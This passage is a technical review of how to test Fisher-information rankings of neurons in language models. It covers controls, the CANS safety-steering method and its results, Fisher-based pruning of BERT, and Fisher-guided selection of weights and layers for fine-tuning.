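Researchers can test a Fisher ranking's predictions by changing the neurons, most obviously by removing the top-ranked ones and seeing whether the model gets worse at the task. It usually will, because removing several hundred neurons of any kind tends to do some damage. Without controls, the drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is correct.

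### How to test a ranking

Researchers should score the neurons on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another. Otherwise the top of the ranking will include neurons that scored high only because of quirks in the scoring prompts, and those same quirks will make the ranking look more accurate than it is.

The experimenter must next choose what replaces a removed neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 at every position in every text. Setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, which may badly damage the model's performance, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. Zeroing therefore tests whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all, and average replacement tests whether it depends on how that output varies.

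The gate score predicts the effect of setting a neuron's activation to zero. The corresponding score for replacing the activation with its average $\bar a$ is the mean square of $\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)\,\partial \log p(y)/\partial a_t$. The average should come from general text. If a neuron outputs 2 throughout the translation prompts and 0 everywhere else, its average over those prompts is 2, so replacing its output with that average would change nothing and make an important neuron look useless.

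The first control is to remove random neurons from the same layers. If 300 of the top 500 neurons are in the last three layers, each random set should have as many neurons in each of those layers as the top 500 does. Otherwise the test may show only that the last layers matter. Several random sets are necessary because even with 19, a ranking no better than chance has a 1 in 20 chance of selecting neurons that do more damage than every random set.

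A stricter control changes neurons with activations of similar size to those of the selected neurons. Changing a neuron with a large activation can alter the residual stream a lot, which may do damage whatever the gradient. If changing the matched neurons does as much damage as changing the selected ones, ranking by activation alone would have worked equally well with less computation. In SwiGLU models, neurons are better matched on activation size multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector, because the scale of the activation alone is arbitrary.

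Finally, researchers also have to measure the damage on other tasks. The table shows made-up accuracy losses, in percentage points, for two rankings that look equally good on translation.

| Neurons removed | Loss on translation | Loss on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 of ranking 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Top 500 of ranking 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 500 random neurons from the same layers | 2 | 2 |
| 500 neurons matched for size | 12 | 11 |

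Both rankings found neurons that matter, but only ranking 1 found neurons specific to translation. The matched neurons suggest that size alone could account for about 12 of the 30 points. The test is worth repeating with 50 and 5,000 neurons, because a ranking can be accurate at the top and poor further down.

None of the studies below includes all of these controls. The most relevant study changes feed-forward neurons in current language models and measures the effect on a target behaviour and on general ability.

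### CANS: Fisher information as a cost

CANS, the steering method of Wu and colleagues, multiplies the activation of each feed-forward neuron $j$ by its own fixed number $\alpha_j$. The aim is, for example, to make a model refuse harmful requests while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. CANS computes two scores for each neuron, using different data for each score.

The first is the target gradient $g_j$, the signed gate gradient for words that express the wanted behaviour. For safety, Wu and colleagues collected 256 of the model's refusals and marked the words that signalled refusal, such as "not ethical". A positive $g_j$ means strengthening the neuron makes those words more likely. To suppress toxic language, Wu and colleagues marked toxic words and reversed the sign.

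The second is the gate score $F_j$ on general text, which estimates how much changing the neuron would disturb the model's ordinary output. To compute it, they gave the model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, sampled four continuations of up to 64 tokens from each, and averaged the squared gate gradients.

With $\delta_j = \alpha_j - 1$ for the change to neuron $j$, the method solves

$$\text{maximize } \sum_j g_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (F_j + \lambda)\,\delta_j^2 \le \epsilon .$$

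The first sum is the predicted gain in log-probability for the target words. The second is the usual prediction for the KL divergence, without interactions, plus a damping term with $\lambda$ equal to the median score. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the total disturbance. At the best solution, a little more budget must bring the same gain whichever neuron receives it, so $g_j$ has to be proportional to $(F_j + \lambda)\delta_j$. This gives

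$$\alpha_j = 1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}},$$

where $c$ is chosen to use up the budget exactly. Here is the calculation for two neurons and a budget of 0.01.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Target gradient $g$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Damped Fisher cost $F + \lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gradient divided by cost | 0.4 | 2 |
| Multiplier $\alpha$ | 1.11 | 1.53 |
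| Share of the budget | 29% | 71% |

A ranking by target gradient would put neuron A first. CANS changes neuron B much more than A, because changing B disturbs general text only a tenth as much. The predicted gain from CANS is 0.075. Multiplying both neurons by the same amount, with the same total disturbance to general text, would give 0.057, and changing only A would give 0.040.

In CANS, a high Fisher score $F_j$ is therefore a reason to leave a neuron unchanged, as it is in elastic weight consolidation. The evidence that a neuron is relevant to refusal comes from $g_j$, so ranking neurons by $F_j$ alone would not identify safety neurons. Selective synaptic dampening also compares target data with general data, but it uses Fisher information for both.

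Because CANS divides by $F_j$, it tends to make the largest relative changes to weak neurons. The Fisher score grows with the square of a neuron's influence, so without damping, a neuron ten times as influential as another would get a multiplier only a tenth as far from 1. Damping limits this effect. For the half of the neurons with scores below the median, the denominator lies between $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, so their multipliers depend mostly on the gradient. Dividing by $F_j$ therefore mainly reduces the changes to neurons in the upper half.

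Some changes are still extreme. At the largest budget for safety on Qwen3-4B, one multiplier differed from 1 by more than 20, far outside the range where a local approximation could hold. For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues limit every multiplier to between 0.25 and 1.75. This limit affected at most 0.352 per cent of neurons, or about 1,600 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B. They then build the multipliers into the outgoing weights, so steering adds no computation when the model runs.

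### Results on behaviour and capability

Wu and colleagues tested three behaviours. For safety, they counted successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. For toxicity, they counted how many of 600 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For hallucination, they counted untrue answers to 400 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. "Capability" is the average score on three benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

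Each table cell gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour, then capability, both in per cent. The gradient-only method strengthens or weakens the 8,000 neurons with the highest target gradients (1,000 for hallucination), all by the same percentage. Except for fine-tuning, the figures are for the setting at which each method suppressed the behaviour most.

| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Gradient only | CANS |
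|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.50 / 74.48 | 8.00 / 74.12 | 1.50 / 71.55 | 1.75 / 73.37 |
| Safety, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.00 / 68.87 | 2.75 / 65.07 | 1.25 / 60.31 | 1.00 / 65.31 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17 / 74.48 | 4.50 / 73.91 | 4.33 / 72.77 | 1.00 / 74.96 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.33 / 36.48 | 17.83 / 34.64 | 17.00 / 36.15 | 16.50 / 37.89 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.50 / 74.79 | 28.75 / 73.48 | 30.00 / 74.39 | 29.75 / 74.90 |
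| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.75 / 73.07 | 12.00 / 71.53 | 3.25 / 68.77 | 0.75 / 73.01 |

On Qwen3-4B, CANS cut the number of successful attacks from 62 to 7 and lowered the capability score by 1.11 points. That score comes from about 1,650 questions, so its standard error is roughly 1 point. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the standard error of the difference should be smaller, but a loss of 1.11 points is still close to the noise. The difference between methods is much clearer on Llama-3, where CANS lowered the score by 3.56 points and the gradient-only method lowered it by 8.56, with almost the same number of successful attacks.

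The fall in hallucination on Llama-3.1 is harder to interpret. The measure counts only whether an answer is true, and "I don't know" is one of the answers whose words CANS learned to promote, so part of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer more often. The automatic judge that marked the test answers also chose the answers used for steering, although the questions were different.

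The target score alone is not enough to judge an intervention, because a model can score well on safety by being too damaged to comply with harmful requests. AurA, another of the baselines, weakens units whose activations distinguish unwanted responses from wanted ones. Applied to safety, it reduced attack success to zero in both models, but capability fell from 68.87 to 12.25 in Llama-3 and from 74.48 to 13.88 in Qwen3.

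### What the baselines can show about the ranking

The lead over the gradient-only method may not come from Fisher information alone, because the two methods also differ in how they change neurons. CANS changes every neuron in proportion to its gradient, and it can strengthen some while weakening others. The gradient-only method changes a fixed number of neurons, all in the same direction and by the same percentage.

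Choosing each method's strongest setting also exaggerates some differences. On Qwen3 safety, strengthening the gradient-only neurons by 40 per cent instead of 50 gives an attack success rate of 2.25 per cent and a capability score of 73.48, compared with 1.75 per cent and 73.37 for CANS. Nine attacks succeed with the gradient-only neurons and seven with CANS, and capability is practically the same, so the paper's best-known result is no evidence that the Fisher scores helped.

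On Llama-3, CANS still had lower attack success when capability was similar. Strengthening the gradient-only neurons by 30 per cent gave 5.25 per cent attack success at a capability of 65.82, compared with 1.00 per cent at 65.31 for CANS. CANS also did clearly better on hallucination with Llama-3.1. The method makes a difference there, but the individual multipliers could be responsible rather than the Fisher scores.

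A cleaner comparison would use the CANS formula with the same cost for every neuron, and adjust the budget until both versions lost the same amount of capability. Another would shuffle the Fisher costs among the neurons in each layer, which keeps the spread of costs but breaks their link to particular neurons. Wu and colleagues include neither comparison, and they don't test steering with random neurons. The comparisons with AurA and other activation-based methods are even less informative about ranking, because those methods also differ in the units they change, how they change them and the data they use.

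### Doubling and halving thousands of neurons

Three smaller experiments in the paper test the scores more directly. In the first, Wu and colleagues drew random sets of neurons from different parts of the target-gradient ranking, two from each part. They strengthened or weakened each set by half and recorded the log-probability of the target words and the behaviour. The change in log-probability accounted for 92.7 per cent of the variation in attack success and 97.8 per cent of the variation in toxicity. A measure based on particular words can therefore track a broad behaviour quite closely, at least when the behaviour involves recognizable words.

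The second experiment doubled the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons, with each set drawn from a different percentile of the Fisher ranking. Doubling moves a neuron's gate from 1 to 2, and removal moves it from 1 to 0. The distance is the same, so the Fisher prediction is the same for both.

The neuron sets that raised KL divergence on general text more when changed also reduced capability more. This supports using KL divergence as a measure of general damage. It is weaker evidence for the Fisher ranking, because the paper compares capability with the measured divergence, not with Fisher percentile. Neurons from different percentiles may also be in different layers, and without a comparison to random neurons from the same layers, the effect of Fisher score can't be separated from the effect of layer.

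The third experiment compares predicted and measured divergence. Halving the output of each neuron in a set changes each gate by 0.5, so the predicted divergence is one eighth of the sum of the neurons' Fisher scores. For sets of 8,000 neurons in two models, almost all the predictions were within 20 per cent of the measured value.

That is surprisingly accurate for a method that leaves out interactions. Suppose all 8,000 neurons have the same gate score, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between their gate gradients. Including interactions would then multiply the prediction by $1 + 7{,}999\rho$, which changes it by no more than 20 per cent only if $\rho$ is within 0.000025 of zero. Particular pairs of neurons may interact strongly, but the positive and negative interactions across the whole set must have nearly cancelled, unless other errors offset their net effect.

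The agreement is good evidence that Fisher scores can predict the effect of moderate changes to large sets of neurons. It doesn't extend to small groups of neurons that can compensate for each other, or to complete removal, which changes each gate by twice as much. Wu and colleagues also define the divergence on the same reference prompts used to compute the Fisher scores, so predictions for other text may be less accurate.

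The choice of reference text seems to matter little. Fisher scores computed on a collection of instructions gave a similar balance between behaviour and capability to scores computed on Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues also steered a Llama-3.1 model against hallucination, then toxicity, then harmful requests. They reused the original model's Fisher scores at each step, and the model still lost less capability than one fine-tuned three times.

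### Removing the lowest-ranked neurons

Pruning tests the other end of the ranking, because removing the lowest-scoring neurons should do little harm if Fisher scores are accurate. Kwon and colleagues tried this in 2022 on BERT base and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning each model for one language task. They computed the empirical Fisher from 2,000 training examples and evaluated the pruned models on separate data.

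The method starts with a computation limit, such as 60 per cent of what the original model uses. For each possible number of attention heads, it keeps as many feed-forward neurons as the limit allows and removes the heads and neurons with the lowest scores. It then chooses the combination in which the removed heads and neurons have the smallest total score.

A second step accounts for interactions within each layer. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each have a score of 0.10, neuron 3 has a score of 0.12, and the method has to remove two. Based on the scores alone, it would remove neurons 1 and 2, which total 0.20. But if 1 and 2 do similar work and the Fisher matrix entry for the pair is 0.09, their combined score is $0.10 + 0.10 + 2 \times 0.09 = 0.38$. Neurons 1 and 3 don't interact, so their combined score is 0.22. The method therefore removes neuron 3 instead of neuron 2. It tries one such swap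 for every removed head or neuron, keeps the number removed from each layer fixed, and ignores interactions between layers.

The last step adjusts the gates of the remaining heads and neurons so that each layer's output stays close to the original. The table gives BERT base's average score over eight tasks with computation limited to 60 per cent of the original.

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
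| Unpruned model | 87.6 |
| Removal by individual scores | 84.5 |
| After swaps for interactions | 85.1 |
| After adjusting the remaining gates | 86.3 |

The second row is the fairest test of the ranking because it comes before the final adjustment, which lets the remaining neurons partly compensate for the removed ones. Removing two fifths of the computation lowered performance by about 3 points. Accounting for interactions within layers recovered 0.6 points, so interactions mattered, but less than the individual scores.

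With the full method, BERT base needed 60 to 70 per cent of its computation to stay within 1 per cent of its original accuracy, and ran up to 1.56 times as fast. Pruning took 39 seconds on average for one group of tasks and 135 seconds for the other. Four earlier methods that retrained the model took between 5 and 33 hours on a single task.

Kwon and colleagues also ranked neurons by weight size and by another gradient-based score. Both methods did much worse than the Fisher method, even after the gates were adjusted. But those methods removed the same fraction of every layer, while the Fisher method could remove more from some layers than from others. Part of its advantage may come from choosing how much to remove from each layer rather than from choosing the right neurons within it.

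The results show that neurons with low scores can be removed fairly safely from a small model that has only one task. They provide little evidence about the highest-scoring neurons, since Kwon and colleagues did not measure damage on other tasks. A current chat model also needs to keep many abilities, and a neuron with a low score on one task may be essential for another. CANS partly addresses this problem by applying the same kind of gate to current Llama and Qwen models and estimating its Fisher information from general text. But it rescales neurons instead of removing them, so it doesn't show how much of a current model Fisher pruning could safely remove.

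### Choosing which weights to train

Much of the work cited for Fisher rankings changes the model by training it. FISH Mask, the method from *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, computes the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix on examples of a task, then trains only the weights with the highest values, keeping the selection fixed throughout. It ranks individual weights rather than neurons.

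Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, used FISH Mask as a baseline for their method, DualSFT. They trained 5 per cent of the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on programming examples, then measured performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on four benchmarks unrelated to programming. The "Overall" score is the average of those two measures.

| Weights trained | HumanEval | Other benchmarks | Overall |
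|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.66 | 50.89 | 39.78 |
| All | 44.72 | 45.24 | 44.98 |
| 5%, FISH Mask | 42.89 | 47.79 | 45.34 |
| 5%, minibatch Fisher, all scoring data | 43.29 | 47.61 | 45.45 |
| 5%, DualSFT first-order score | 43.90 | 49.07 | 46.49 |
| 5%, full DualSFT score | 44.51 | 49.76 | 47.13 |

Training the FISH Mask weights achieved most of the improvement in programming and preserved more of the other abilities than training all the weights. Chen and colleagues also tried four other Fisher variants, including the minibatch version in the table, and computed all four after a short initial round of training instead of before it. All five Fisher rankings led to overall scores between 45.16 and 45.61, so the choice among them made no clear difference here.

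DualSFT's first-order score for a weight is the gradient of the training loss multiplied by the gradient of a validation loss. The validation loss includes the loss on the new task and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. If a weight has a training gradient of 2 and a validation gradient of −1, training would move it in a direction that increases the validation loss. Its squared training gradient is 4, so it would rank high by Fisher score, but its first-order DualSFT score is −2, which puts it near the bottom. The full DualSFT score adds a correction for curvature.

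With the same starting point, data and learning rate, replacing the minibatch Fisher ranking with the first-order score improved the overall result by 1.04 points. Most of the gain came from benchmarks unrelated to programming. The difference on HumanEval was 0.61 points, or one problem out of 164. These results therefore support using signed scores mainly to avoid damaging unrelated abilities, although the full score improved HumanEval a little more.

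None of these comparisons includes a model with a random 5 per cent of its weights trained, so we cannot tell how much of FISH Mask's result comes from Fisher information and how much from changing fewer weights. The random mask would need to select as many weights in each matrix as FISH Mask does, for the same reason that random neurons should come from the same layers as the ranked ones.

Chen and colleagues had some success using Fisher information to protect a model's old abilities. They compared several ways of steering selection away from changes that would harm the original model, using a version of DualSFT that selected both weights and training examples. The average score on the unrelated benchmarks was 47.28 with no protection, 49.93 with a term based on diagonal Fisher information and 50.54 with their own method. As in CANS, high Fisher information on old behaviour helped identify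 changes to avoid.

### Choosing which layers to train

A score for a layer averages over millions of weights, so it is even less like a neuron ranking. Lodha and colleagues used such scores to choose up to five of BERT base's 12 layers to train. They nearly matched full fine-tuning on most tasks, but their results were weaker on textual entailment and sentence similarity. They also found that the order of the layers hardly changed over ten passes through the training data, so researchers can choose layers before training starts. But their main comparison was with training the whole model, and with so few layers to choose from, a random choice might have done quite well too.

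In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to larger models. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. Their version, LS-LoRA, puts adapters only in selected layers, whereas ordinary LoRA puts them in every layer.

Although the idea comes from Fisher information, LS-LoRA doesn't select layers by Fisher score. It measures the cosine similarity between the vector entering a layer and the vector leaving it, and chooses layers where the similarity is low. This needs only forward passes and no answers. Across four models and two tasks, the similarity had a rank correlation of −0.76 to −0.91 with the average empirical Fisher score of each layer, so the two selections should overlap heavily. (The p-values given for Llama-3.2-1B fit a model with 32 layers, but it has 16. The correlations would still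 be significant.)

The table shows average accuracy after training on mathematics. EWC-LoRA adds the penalty from elastic weight consolidation to ordinary LoRA.

| Method | 1B: mathematics | 1B: common sense | 3B: mathematics | 3B: common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in every layer | 51.8 | 25.8 | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| EWC-LoRA | 51.9 | 27.5 | 65.2 | 50.9 |
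| LS-LoRA | 52.2 | 31.8 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

LS-LoRA learned mathematics about as well as the other methods and forgot much less. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score on common-sense questions fell by 1 point instead of 15. This is a strong result for choosing layers, but LS-LoRA also trains fewer adapters than the methods in the table, and having fewer adapters could reduce forgetting no matter which layers they are in.

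### Why good training results don't locate a skill

Fine-tuning results show where a model can learn a task, but not which neurons already perform it. The Fisher information of a neuron's outgoing weights can be high even when removing the neuron would have no effect. Fine-tuning may then give that neuron a large role in the task that it didn't have before.

Many different parts of a model can also learn the same task. Pang and colleagues found that, for both mathematics and code, Fisher scores were generally high in the early layers, lower in the later ones and high again at the very end. Their rule should therefore select many early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, DualSFT mostly chose weights from later layers. The first ten layers contained 35.7 per cent of the available weights but only 8.2 per cent of those it selected for programming. Both methods worked well, so success in training does not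 seem to show where a model performs programming.

The effect on other abilities is also misleading evidence that the selected weights serve only the trained task. When a method trains 5 per cent of the weights and causes little forgetting, the natural explanation is that the other 95 per cent stayed the same. The selected weights may serve many tasks, and the changes made during training may be too small to harm them. Ji and colleagues, for example, improved mathematics by training units that nearly every task depends on.

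To find out whether the selected neurons perform the task, researchers have to change them in the original model, before any training. For programming, they could add up the Fisher information of each neuron's weights, replace the top neurons' activations with their averages, and measure how far the HumanEval score falls from its original 28.66 per cent. They should then train the same neurons, and run both tests on random neurons from the same layers for comparison. If replacing the selected neurons does more damage but training works equally well for both sets, the ranking has found neurons that the model already uses, but it has no particular advantage for choosing what to train. If replacing either set does the same damage but training works better for the selected one, the ranking is useful for fine-tuning but doesn't show where the model currently does its programming.
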